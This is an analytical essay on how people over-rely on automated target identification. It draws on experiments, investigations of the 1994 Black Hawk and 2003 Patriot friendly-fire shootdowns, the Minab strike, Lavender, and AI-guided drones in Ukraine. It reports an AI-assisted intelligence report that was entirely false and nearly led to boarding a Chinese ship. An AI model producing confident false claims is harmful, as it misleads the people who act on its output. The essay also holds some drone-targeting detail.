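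Participants relied on the device more when they trusted it more, but they had difficulty estimating how reliable it was. A soldier who misjudges a device's reliability can therefore rely on it too much or too little. The same soldier could make both mistakes with the same device if its reliability changed during a mission.

What people say about trusting machines doesn't always predict what they do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by a robot described following it blindly. They may have been right about themselves, and moral advice differs from identification. But Holbrook's participants let a robot change their decision about a missile without needing to trust its morals.

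### What changes how much people rely on an aid

Telling people how reliable the device was corrected much of the problem. In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants who knew the true reliability trusted the device and relied on it appropriately. This is a simple measure, but the figure has to be true for the place where the soldier is. If the device misses one friend in five and half the people encountered are friends, 17 per cent of those it leaves unidentified are friends. If nine in ten are friends, that share rises to 64 per cent, and a soldier told only the lower figure could kill friends by mistake.

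A later experiment in the same project compared displays that combined the identification and its reliability in one symbol with displays that separated them. According to Bryant, the combined display led to more appropriate reliance, and participants distinguished targets better when the symbol faded as reliability fell. A soldier with little time probably finds a faint symbol easier to use than a number in the corner of the screen.

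Showing an aid's confidence can also make people follow it when they shouldn't. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people a target-detection task with an aid described as either an expert or a novice. The aid displayed 75, 50 or 25 per cent confidence. People were more willing to follow it when it was described as an expert and showed high confidence. That helps if the confidence is justified, but displaying overconfident scores like those General Simpson described would make people more likely to accept wrong identifications.

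A description of the aid's testing can have a similar effect. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy in the experiment. The cadets' response to the label was sensible, but a label that overstated a weapon's testing would probably sway them too.

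An aid can influence identification without labelling targets as friend or enemy. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* describes an experiment in which 28 soldiers searched a virtual environment by day and night. The software highlighted targets of one identity more often than the other, so the highlighting could hint at which side a target was on. Drone software trained mostly on enemy vehicles could also highlight enemies more often than friends. An operator might learn that a box usually means an enemy, and then rely on that association when the software boxes a friend.

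The effect of time pressure on error rates is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds both cut the time from ten seconds to seven and completely hid a feature of the aircraft, so the study can't separate the two effects. Deferring to the AI may also be reasonable when part of the evidence is missing. Extra time helps an operator only if he can use it to learn more. Holbrook's participants could study the final picture for as long as they liked, but they still deferred to the machine in most disagreements because the mark they needed was gone.

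Asking for the person's judgement before showing the advice is a popular safeguard, but it is clearly not enough by itself. All three studies of aircraft and drone strikes did this, and Holbrook's participants still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. None of the three compared this order with showing the advice first, so we can't tell from them how much it helps. It does at least record what the person thought before seeing the advice, which would let a commander see where the person and the software disagreed.

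Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see the advice, or showing it only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the task was to plan healthy meals.

### From volunteers and cadets to drone crews

Experiments with students and online volunteers can show that an effect exists and roughly which changes make it larger or smaller, but they are a poor guide to its size in a trained crew. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol, and experience with tanks would not have helped them. Holbrook and colleagues write that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for tests with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

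The West Point study gives some reason to expect trained people to resist wrong advice better, but it doesn't show that military training was the cause. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and they took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022. They were also much better at the task, although the analysis adjusted for practice scores. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which took about 12 minutes, and no one's life depended on their answers.

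Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. This is true only on a narrow definition, because researchers have also tested unreliable identification aids on serving soldiers. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification system that worked either every time or 60 per cent of the time. The amount of light their goggles let through also varied, and this had a statistically significant effect on the results. The sample was very small, but the soldiers had to find a target, identify it and shoot, which is much closer to a crew's work than an online survey is.

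The advice in these surveys was wrong about half the time, but an army would be unlikely to buy such an inaccurate aid. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the software be right 200 times in a row has little reason to look closely at the next target. The surveys may therefore underestimate how often a tired crew would approve a wrong target.

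They also leave out mistakes people make when the software fails to report something. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice moved on to the next round, so the researchers could not measure whether people overlook what an aid misses. A drone crew, for example, could miss an ambulance parked beside a tank because the software drew a box only around the tank.

Participants also could not ask anyone else. A crew can, and where both sides use the same tanks, this may matter more than how much the crew trusts the software. In the earlier example of the mixed area, the software nominated 150 friendly tanks for attack, and mud hid the markings on 125 of them. An operator who judged the tanks independently of the software, and was right about 80 per cent of them, would stop 120 of those attacks. An operator who sees only the drone's video and approves any tank without a visible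 marking can catch mistakes only among the 25 tanks with visible markings, so at 80 per cent accuracy he would stop 20.

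## What incident records show about wrong targets approved by people

Checking a target with someone else works only if the crew asks and the person who knows the answer passes it on. On 14 April 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq twice told the crew of a control aircraft that they had found radar contacts they couldn't identify. The aircraft's equipment was receiving friendly codes from those contacts, but nobody on board told the pilots. The pilots shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people in them.

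This case and the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 are the best evidence of how people come to approve wrong targets, because investigators could examine recordings, equipment and the crews' testimony. None of them involved software trained on pictures. Several newer cases involve software that sorts intelligence or proposes targets, but the public knows about those mostly from press reports.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

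The helicopters were part of an operation to protect Kurds in northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, fighters searched the zone by radar first each day, and no other aircraft was to enter until they had finished. The army's Black Hawks, which carried a liaison team to Kurdish villages, didn't fit this routine. Their timetable was uncertain, so the daily flight schedule listed them "as required" and gave no times. The pilots of the two F-15 fighters therefore had some reason to think any aircraft they met in the zone wasn't friendly.

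When they found two slow contacts, they queried them by IFF. The system had several modes, each with its own codes.

| IFF mode | What the helicopters sent | What the F-15 pilots received |
|---|---|---|
| I, a general code | The code for flights outside the zone | Nothing |
| II, a code for each aircraft | The correct code | Nothing |
| IV, an encrypted code | Unclear, because the shoot-down wrecked the equipment | One brief friendly reply, then nothing |

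The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the lack of a reply on the wrong Mode I code. Black Hawk crews used that code routinely, and nobody had told them it was wrong. But GAO concluded that the code could not explain the missing reply, because with the settings the lead pilot described, his set should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. Investigators never found out why it didn't. For the Mode IV failure, the board president's opinion, which GAO reprinted, lists several possible reasons, including wrong settings, mountains in the way, and two nearby helicopters whose replies garbled each other.

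The lead pilot later put the one friendly reply down to an "anomaly" in his equipment. It deserved more weight than that. Suppose that a friendly helicopter's reply gets through half the time and that a glitch produces a false friendly reply once in 100 queries (both figures are invented). The two pilots made four Mode IV queries between them and got one reply. If the queries were independent, the odds that the contact was friendly should have risen about sixfold:

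(0.5 × 0.5³) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99³) ≈ 6.4

Three silences are weak evidence of an enemy when replies often fail, and one encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend.

The control aircraft was an AWACS, a large radar plane whose crew directed the fighters and identified unknown aircraft. Its consoles started showing the helicopters' IFF replies about seven minutes before the shoot-down. The replies became more frequent over three minutes and were then continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen for the crew to tell them apart. Four of the crew had access to the replies, but the board found no evidence that any of them noticed or acted on them. The controllers knew that the Black Hawks had left Zakhu, a staging point in northern Iraq, and were flying further into the zone, but they didn't regard helicopter flights as a full part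 of the operation. Their commander had flown only once in the previous three months and wasn't currently qualified. The helicopter crews couldn't correct anyone because their radios were on a different frequency.

The rules also required the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight, and each pilot made one pass. The lead pilot told GAO that he looked for "between 3 and 4 seconds", and his wingman estimated that he himself looked for two to three. The board's president concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have seen any markings at their speed, height and distance. The Black Hawks had wing-mounted fuel tanks where the Hind, a Soviet-designed attack helicopter that Iraq flew, carries weapons. Neither pilot had received recent, adequate training in telling aircraft apart.

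The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters as Hinds, then inferred their allegiance from their type and location. He saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, but assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He acknowledged that they could have been Syrian or Iranian Hinds, so even a correct identification of the type would not have established whose they were.

The lead pilot then asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the board thought the lead pilot could reasonably have heard it as agreement. A military judge who investigated the charges against the wingman concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the answer came. If so, the answer played no part in his decision to attack. The wingman, an instructor and squadron supervisor,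 was the more senior of the two, but he let the attack go on without saying that he hadn't identified the helicopters. He told GAO that they "should have taken another pass".

The fighter pilots had no need to hurry. The helicopters threatened nobody, and the mission director said that the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone. Under a standing order meant to slow things down, pilots had to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to stop them. The pilots never called him. He had overheard the exchange, but he testified that he didn't think they were committed to an attack yet and had no idea that they would move so fast.

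Rivalry may have contributed to the haste. F-16 pilots had scored the operation's only fighter shoot-down, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The task force commander thought this was part of the reason for the hurry, and said a call up the chain of command would have slowed things down and ruined the F-15 pilots' chance of a shoot-down. But GAO says it is hard to predict whether such a call would have changed the outcome.

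An official who took part in the later inquiries counted more than 130 separate mistakes. Many of them had the same source, so the accident didn't require 130 unlikely things to coincide. Nobody had included the helicopters in the planning of the air operation, so the schedule gave no times for them, the radios didn't match, the controllers didn't feel responsible for them, and the pilots didn't expect them. A series of checks gives much less protection than it seems to when one omission weakens several of them at once.

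The first changes began the next day and mostly supplied the missing information. Commanders put helicopter flight times in the daily schedule, fitted radios that let helicopter crews talk to fighter pilots, and required every crew to confirm by voice that its aircraft's Mode IV worked before entering the zone. They also had white stripes painted on the rotor blades and tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, a controller, who was acquitted. The Air Force later barred both fighter pilots from flying duties for three years.

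### The Patriot shoot-downs, 2003

The F-15 pilots classified their targets by eye. Nine years later, in the invasion of Iraq, a computer did this for the crews of Patriot, an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and launchers for interceptor missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen.

Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which threaten a battery by homing in on its radar signal.

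On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, records that a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried the object by IFF and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

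The computer misclassified a Tornado descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile. It classified objects by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria always risk missing a real missile, but intelligence about the enemy can reduce that risk, because a battery in Kuwait didn't need to recognise missiles that Iraq didn't own.

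Misclassifying the aircraft as a missile also made it appear hostile. A missile diving at the crew's own radar is hostile by definition, so once the screen showed one instead of an aircraft, which could have been friendly, the crew had no obvious reason to ask whose it was.

Several checks could still have saved the Tornado, and each failed for a different reason:

- **IFF on the aircraft.** The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had tested it successfully before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered a single query during the mission. A procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew couldn't follow it because they didn't know.
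- **IFF at the battery.** All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded.
- **The wider picture.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and the inquiry thought that a fuller view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.
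- **Routing.** The Tornado flew the published speed and height for a return to base. Whoever wrote that procedure hadn't taken the position of the Patriot batteries into account.
- **Time.** If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Waiting was the only check that needed no equipment, but the army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, not false alarms. If the icon had been correct, waiting could have killed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that American investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

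The Patriot crew followed its orders, unlike the pilots in 1994, who ignored an order meant to slow them down. The crew did accept a wrong answer from a machine, but "automation bias", the term people often apply to the shoot-down, suggests a lapse of attention. These operators had an icon, no IFF reply, a minute to decide, and instructions to trust the icon, so it is hard to say what a more sceptical crew would have based its doubts on.

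The second shoot-down, on 2 April, was of a US Navy F/A-18. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television report, names its pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30. Much less information is public about this shoot-down than about the first. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, states that the Patriot system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Since the Tornado was classified as the anti-radiation missile, the F/A-18 must have been classified as the ballistic missile. This was also a class error, and a worse one for the pilot, because the battery was there to destroy ballistic missiles. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't give the crew's decision time or explain how the software mistook a jet for a ballistic missile.

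In a third incident, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Defense Science Board says the battery appeared to be an enemy missile system. The pilot had correctly identified the target as an air-defence battery and mistaken only its allegiance.

### One loss in 20,000 flights

Unlike most accident reports, the Defense Science Board's report indicates how many chances for error there were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during 30 days of war. Patriot units shot down two of these aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, so by this measure the system was very safe.

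In the same war, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable one. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their eleven targets were friendly, though two cases are too few for a precise percentage. This share is much higher than the share of friendly flights that were engaged, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The same effect occurs with friendly tanks in a mixed area.

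The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. It concluded that automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

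The Defense Science Board criticized the failures of Mode IV identification friend or foe (IFF), which "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that this had never led to a proper fix. It also found that the links between Patriot, AWACS and the navy's Aegis ships were far less complete than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

Its main remedy for Patriot was to give operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

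The British changes are more obviously useful. They would have told the Tornado's crew that their IFF was dead, and the crew would then have followed a known procedure. More operator control helps only if the operator has something to go on besides the icon. A battery crew with full control, no Mode 1 codes and no link to headquarters might well have fired anyway. Operator control also takes seconds that a battery under a real salvo of missiles may not have. The board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would require the same crew to be both fast and skeptical.

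### The school in Minab

A Patriot crew judges a moving object in a minute, while a decision-support system mostly works with stored intelligence about places and people. That intelligence may be months or years old when somebody orders a strike, but the file may look complete and certain to the person who approves the strike.

On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, puts the toll at more than 150 people, mostly children, while Hehir puts it at nearly 200 children and teachers. The figures may not conflict, since "more than 150" is only a minimum, but neither article explains who counted.

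According to Keating, the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system. If so, the mistake concerned the target's status. The coordinates may have been exact and the weapon may have worked perfectly, but the attack was still directed at a protected building because the target record was out of date. Better image recognition in the weapon wouldn't have helped unless someone had programmed it to abort the attack if it detected a school.

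The system is Maven, command software made by the American company Palantir, and its role in the strike is disputed. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Minab was one of 1,000 targets hit that day in a barrage that Maven made possible. Hehir says that the blame has fallen mainly on human error. Both accounts can be true, because people enter the data, approve the strikes and decide how many to carry out. Maven might have used the old record to recommend the school as a target, or merely stored a target that people had chosen long before. It might also have contributed only by letting commanders order more strikes than their staff could check. The public accounts don't establish which of these happened, and each would require a different fix.

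People can check targets even at a rate of 1,000 in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, because many analysts can work at once. If an analyst spends half an hour on each target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. A large military can manage that, and its analysts can do most of the work before the war starts if the targets are buildings, which don't move. Hehir reports that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State. As the war goes on, analysts have to find and check new targets at the pace of the strikes, which makes it much harder to spend half an hour on each.

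Keating reports that Palantir has since changed the software so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. That should catch a file that contains old or contradictory information. It won't catch a file that is consistent but wrong unless the review adds new evidence, such as a recent picture of the building. Showing a date beside each piece of evidence would be a cruder safeguard, but it would at least let the person approving the strike see how old the information is.

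### The Chinese ship

According to Keating, CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. Officers believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme because of a report that an analyst had produced using AI. The report was "entirely false", and military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident "almost started a war".

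Nobody doubted that the ship was Chinese, but the claim about its cargo, which was the reason to board it, was false. A camera on one of those aircraft could have confirmed the ship's identity from every angle without revealing the error.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, or trusting a machine too much. The facts he reports don't establish that, since he also says CNN's account doesn't show exactly how the analyst used AI. A chatbot may have invented the cargo or accurately summarised a bad source, or the analyst may have asked a leading question and left out the caveats in the answer, and only some of these would be automation bias.

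Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without saying where they came from or how uncertain they were. AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. The danger grows with each person who handles the report. The analyst may know that a paragraph came from a chatbot, but the commander who launches the aircraft sees only a finished assessment, and his approval adds no new evidence.

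Nobody boarded the ship, so some check did work, though late. Keating says it is unclear how the error came to light. This would be worth knowing, since no other check in the account succeeded. If another analyst traced the claim back to its source, an army can make that step routine, which it can't do if somebody just happened to recognise the ship.

### Lavender

The most serious claims about rubber-stamping concern the targeting of people. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identifies suspected members of Hamas. According to Keating's summary of the report, they did so despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time, and this contributed to the high number of civilian deaths. Hehir also writes that operators in Gaza took only seconds to verify and approve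 a target.

The Israeli army disputes this. In a reply published in 2024, it said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The army and *+972* disagree partly about whether to call the system AI, but a database that cross-references sources can produce a list of suspects whatever it is called. The substantive disagreement is about what the analysts did. The army describes its rules, while *+972* describes what people did under pressure, so both accounts could be accurate. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, what they looked at and how many names they rejected would settle much of this disagreement.

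If the 10 per cent figure is right, it is the error rate of the software's nominations, and it covers errors about both whether a man belongs to Hamas and whether the law allows an attack on him. A person who looks at each name for a few seconds may catch hardly any of these errors, because the evidence that a man isn't a fighter lies in his history and contacts, which take time to read. The figure does not measure how many wrong names the analysts caught.

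### The refusals that nobody records

Every case here has the same gap. When a machine proposes a target and a person decides, there are four possible results, and they leave very different evidence.

| | The person approves | The person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The target is right | A routine strike, with no inquiry | A missed enemy, often never discovered |
| The target is wrong | An incident, if someone finds out | A near miss, seldom written down |

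To know how well people catch a machine's mistakes, one needs the whole bottom row:

share of wrong targets approved = wrong targets approved ÷ (wrong targets approved + wrong targets refused)

Accident investigations show how many wrong targets people approved, but not how many they rejected. Suppose that two armies each attack five wrong targets in a year. In the first, the software proposed only those five, and people approved them all. In the second, it proposed 500 wrong targets, and people stopped 495. Both armies would have five accident reports, even though the human check failed every time in the first and only one time in 100 in the second.

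Incident records occasionally include near misses, usually because something else made them memorable. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and didn't alert his superiors. A week before the Black Hawk shoot-down, the officer with the authority to stop attacks ordered two F-15s away from an Iraqi aircraft because he had worked out that it was outside the no-fly zone. The pilots ignored him at first. GAO knew about this successful check largely because the accident a week later had made it relevant. If a Patriot crew had waited 30 seconds until an icon changed, it would probably have had nothing to report.

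Incident records can also omit wrong approvals. The fullest investigations here concern friendly fire, partly because an army notices when one of its own aircraft doesn't come back and knows who was on board. It may never learn that a man it killed in a distant town was a shopkeeper. Even when it learns of a wrong strike, it may not know what part the software played. Hehir writes that the US Defense Department, asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used.

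Investigators' lists of causes have a related weakness because they draw only on cases that went wrong. The RAF inquiry named the battery's missing communications equipment as a contributory factor, which is plausible, but other batteries may have had poor links without firing on friendly aircraft. Measuring how much a missing link raises the risk would require comparing batteries with and without working links, including all those where nothing went wrong. The same holds for the F-15 pilots' lack of recent recognition training, since many pilots with the same gap may have flown over Iraq without incident.

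One such case still refutes the claim that a person's approval guarantees a lawful target. It can also expose a fault that nobody had thought to test for, like an IFF set that fails without triggering a warning light. To calculate an error rate, an army would have to log every target its software proposes, what the person saw, how long they took to decide, and the reason for any refusal. It would then have to check a sample of both approved and refused targets to find out which decisions were right.

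## What use in Ukraine shows

Nobody has published a log of that kind from the war in Ukraine. Most of the evidence comes from drone makers, officers and officials, who have reasons to make their own weapons look good or the enemy's look frightening. A little comes from wreckage. Outsiders have confirmed very few of these people's claims, so it matters who made each one.

### A person picks the target and software steers

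Crews mostly use terminal guidance, in which a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian troops already use drones this way. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone regiment, described his unit's drones similarly in an interview that the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal repeated, and said they never select and attack a target without an operator.

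Russian crews seem to work much the same way. The April 2026 Euromaidan Press article *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. She said that a Russian operator still has to determine the target, and that the drones are increasingly able to pursue it afterwards.

A press feature reposted as *Ukranian Drones* describes one such attack, on a warehouse in Borysivka in 2025. After human-piloted drones had missed the warehouse, a semi-autonomous drone called the Bumblebee hit an outer wall and exploded, while another drone filmed the result. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers. According to a manufacturer's pamphlet, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights, but that figure doesn't show how many hit anything.

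The software can now lock on from farther away. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, puts the range at 300 metres originally, about one kilometre on average in combat now, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. A longer range gives more protection from jamming, but the pilot approves the attack earlier and with a worse view. The table shows this for a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour with a hypothetical camera whose picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 30 degrees.

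| Distance at lock-on | Time until the strike | Width of a 7-metre tank | Width of a 1-metre painted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 seconds | 56 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 17 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 8 pixels | 1 pixel |

At two kilometres, the pilot might still recognise a vehicle but could not make out a triangle painted on it. A programmer for Ukraine's National Guard, known as "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that software also becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels wide. The pilot's approval at that distance is therefore a weak safeguard unless a reconnaissance drone or a unit report has already established whose vehicle it is.

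### What the reported hit rates measure

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Her summary doesn't state how many flights the rates are based on, so they are best read as estimates by people who use or sell the drones.

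The figures also aren't quite consistent. According to the same summary, strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which is right if the rate starts at 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent the improvement is seven- or eightfold. CSIS adds that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That matches the hit rates well, since a hit takes about eight drones on average at a 12 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But the same people may have supplied both sets of numbers, so the match doesn't confirm either.

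A success here also does not necessarily mean a precise hit, because Ukrainian forces expect such a drone to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point of the target. The drones were scarce too. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Units may have saved the AI-enhanced ones for their best crews or for easier targets, which would make the software look better than it was.

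UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air, have success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance. It doesn't identify who measured these rates or give the rate without AI.

Even so, the improvement is probably real and large, because jamming ruins many attacks by piloted drones.

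These rates don't measure how often pilots chose the right target, because a drone that destroys a friendly tank also counts as a hit. Suppose that pilots make 1,000 attacks and choose a friendly vehicle by mistake in 10 of them, a figure invented for illustration. If 15 per cent of the drones hit, the army loses one or two of its own vehicles and destroys about 148 of the enemy's. If 75 per cent hit, it loses seven or eight and destroys about 742. In both cases one hit in 100 is on a friendly vehicle, so the army loses the same number of its own vehicles for each enemy vehicle it destroys. But at the higher hit rate, a pilot's mistake is five times as likely to kill someone. When it took eight drones to hit one tank, pilots also had eight chances to notice that the tank was theirs.

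### Why developers and units keep a person in the decision

In a 2025 interview, Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said that drones could already combine target recognition with autonomous flight, but that Ukrainian forces didn't let them attack on their own because there were still too many mistakes and false positives. She mentioned cases in which software classed a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody was killed, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they couldn't delegate such decisions to a machine.

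This is the clearest example from the war of software misjudging which side someone is on, but the account is second-hand and very short. Bondar didn't say when it happened, what kind of weapon was involved or how anyone noticed the mistake. She also didn't say how many soldiers the software had classed correctly, so we can't calculate an error rate.

Bondar said that Ukraine doesn't make ethical questions its first priority and keeps people in the decision "more from a safety standpoint rather than an ethical one". That makes the practice fragile, because a commander who keeps a person involved only to avoid mistakes has no reason to continue once the software makes fewer mistakes than the person.

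DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people. Vadym, who runs the company and gave only his first name, told the BBC that the guns have no automatic firing option because Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may be wearing the same uniform. "We can enable it," he said, but the company first needs more feedback from ground forces about when automatic firing would be safe.

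His caution makes sense for a gun at a Ukrainian position, because most of the people who walk past it are Ukrainian. As an invented example, suppose that in one week the gun's camera picks up friendly soldiers 500 times and enemy soldiers 5 times, and that software reads their armbands correctly 99 per cent of the time. An automatic gun would fire at friendly soldiers about five times and at enemies about five times. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would still fire at a friendly soldier about once every two weeks. A person at the controls may do much better with the same picture by knowing that a patrol is due back at six.

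Other soldiers complain that the software overlooks targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could see. The developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, but it still missed "quite a lot of stuff". He thought fixing this was only a matter of time. A person who only approves or refuses the software's proposals wouldn't catch the targets it misses, so someone has to watch the whole video feed, which limits how much labour the software saves.

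Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of The Fourth Law, told the BBC that an autonomous system can see a target sooner than a human and be more agile. He described a drone that a soldier would launch from a phone app and that would then find the target, bomb it, assess the damage and fly home. He claimed that thousands of such systems could be in place by the end of 2026. Yuriy Myronenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, told the BBC that no such system existed yet, though Ukraine had partly built the technology into some devices. In April 2026, Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that weapons able to do the whole job alone still didn't exist, so Azhnyuk's date looks optimistic.

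Azhnyuk may well be right about speed and eyesight, which matter most against a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. A drone recognised as a Shahed is also almost certainly Russian. Speed and eyesight don't help much in telling which side a soldier is on when he wears a uniform that both armies use.

Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty and that its next version would match the best drone pilots. In his demonstration, a percentage appeared above each vehicle, lower for distant ones and up to 90 for some nearby. Those numbers look like confidence scores rather than measured accuracy. All the vehicles he showed were Russian, so the demonstration didn't test whether the model would have given a Ukrainian T-72 the same score.

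### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. According to a summary of his remarks by the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during a Ukrainian counter-offensive about two years earlier. After flying for about ten minutes, the drones switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they searched the area and attacked whatever their recognition software found. Operators received no video and couldn't intervene.

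Afterwards, operators flew ordinary drones over the area to inspect the results, which Kokhanovskyy summed up as "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. Other outlets made the number more definite or larger when they repeated it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two soldiers killed, though it adds "if true", and Glavcom reports several.

All of this is the maker's claim. Nobody has published video of the attack, and UNITED24 Media calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers have died in an attack of this kind. The inspection flights could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but artillery and piloted drones leave those behind too, especially during a counter-offensive. Linking the damage to the ten quadcopters would require pictures of the same ground from just before the attack, or drone fragments beside the truck. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest,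 since he now works on automatic interception of Shaheds and Ukraine's rules still require a person to confirm the attack.

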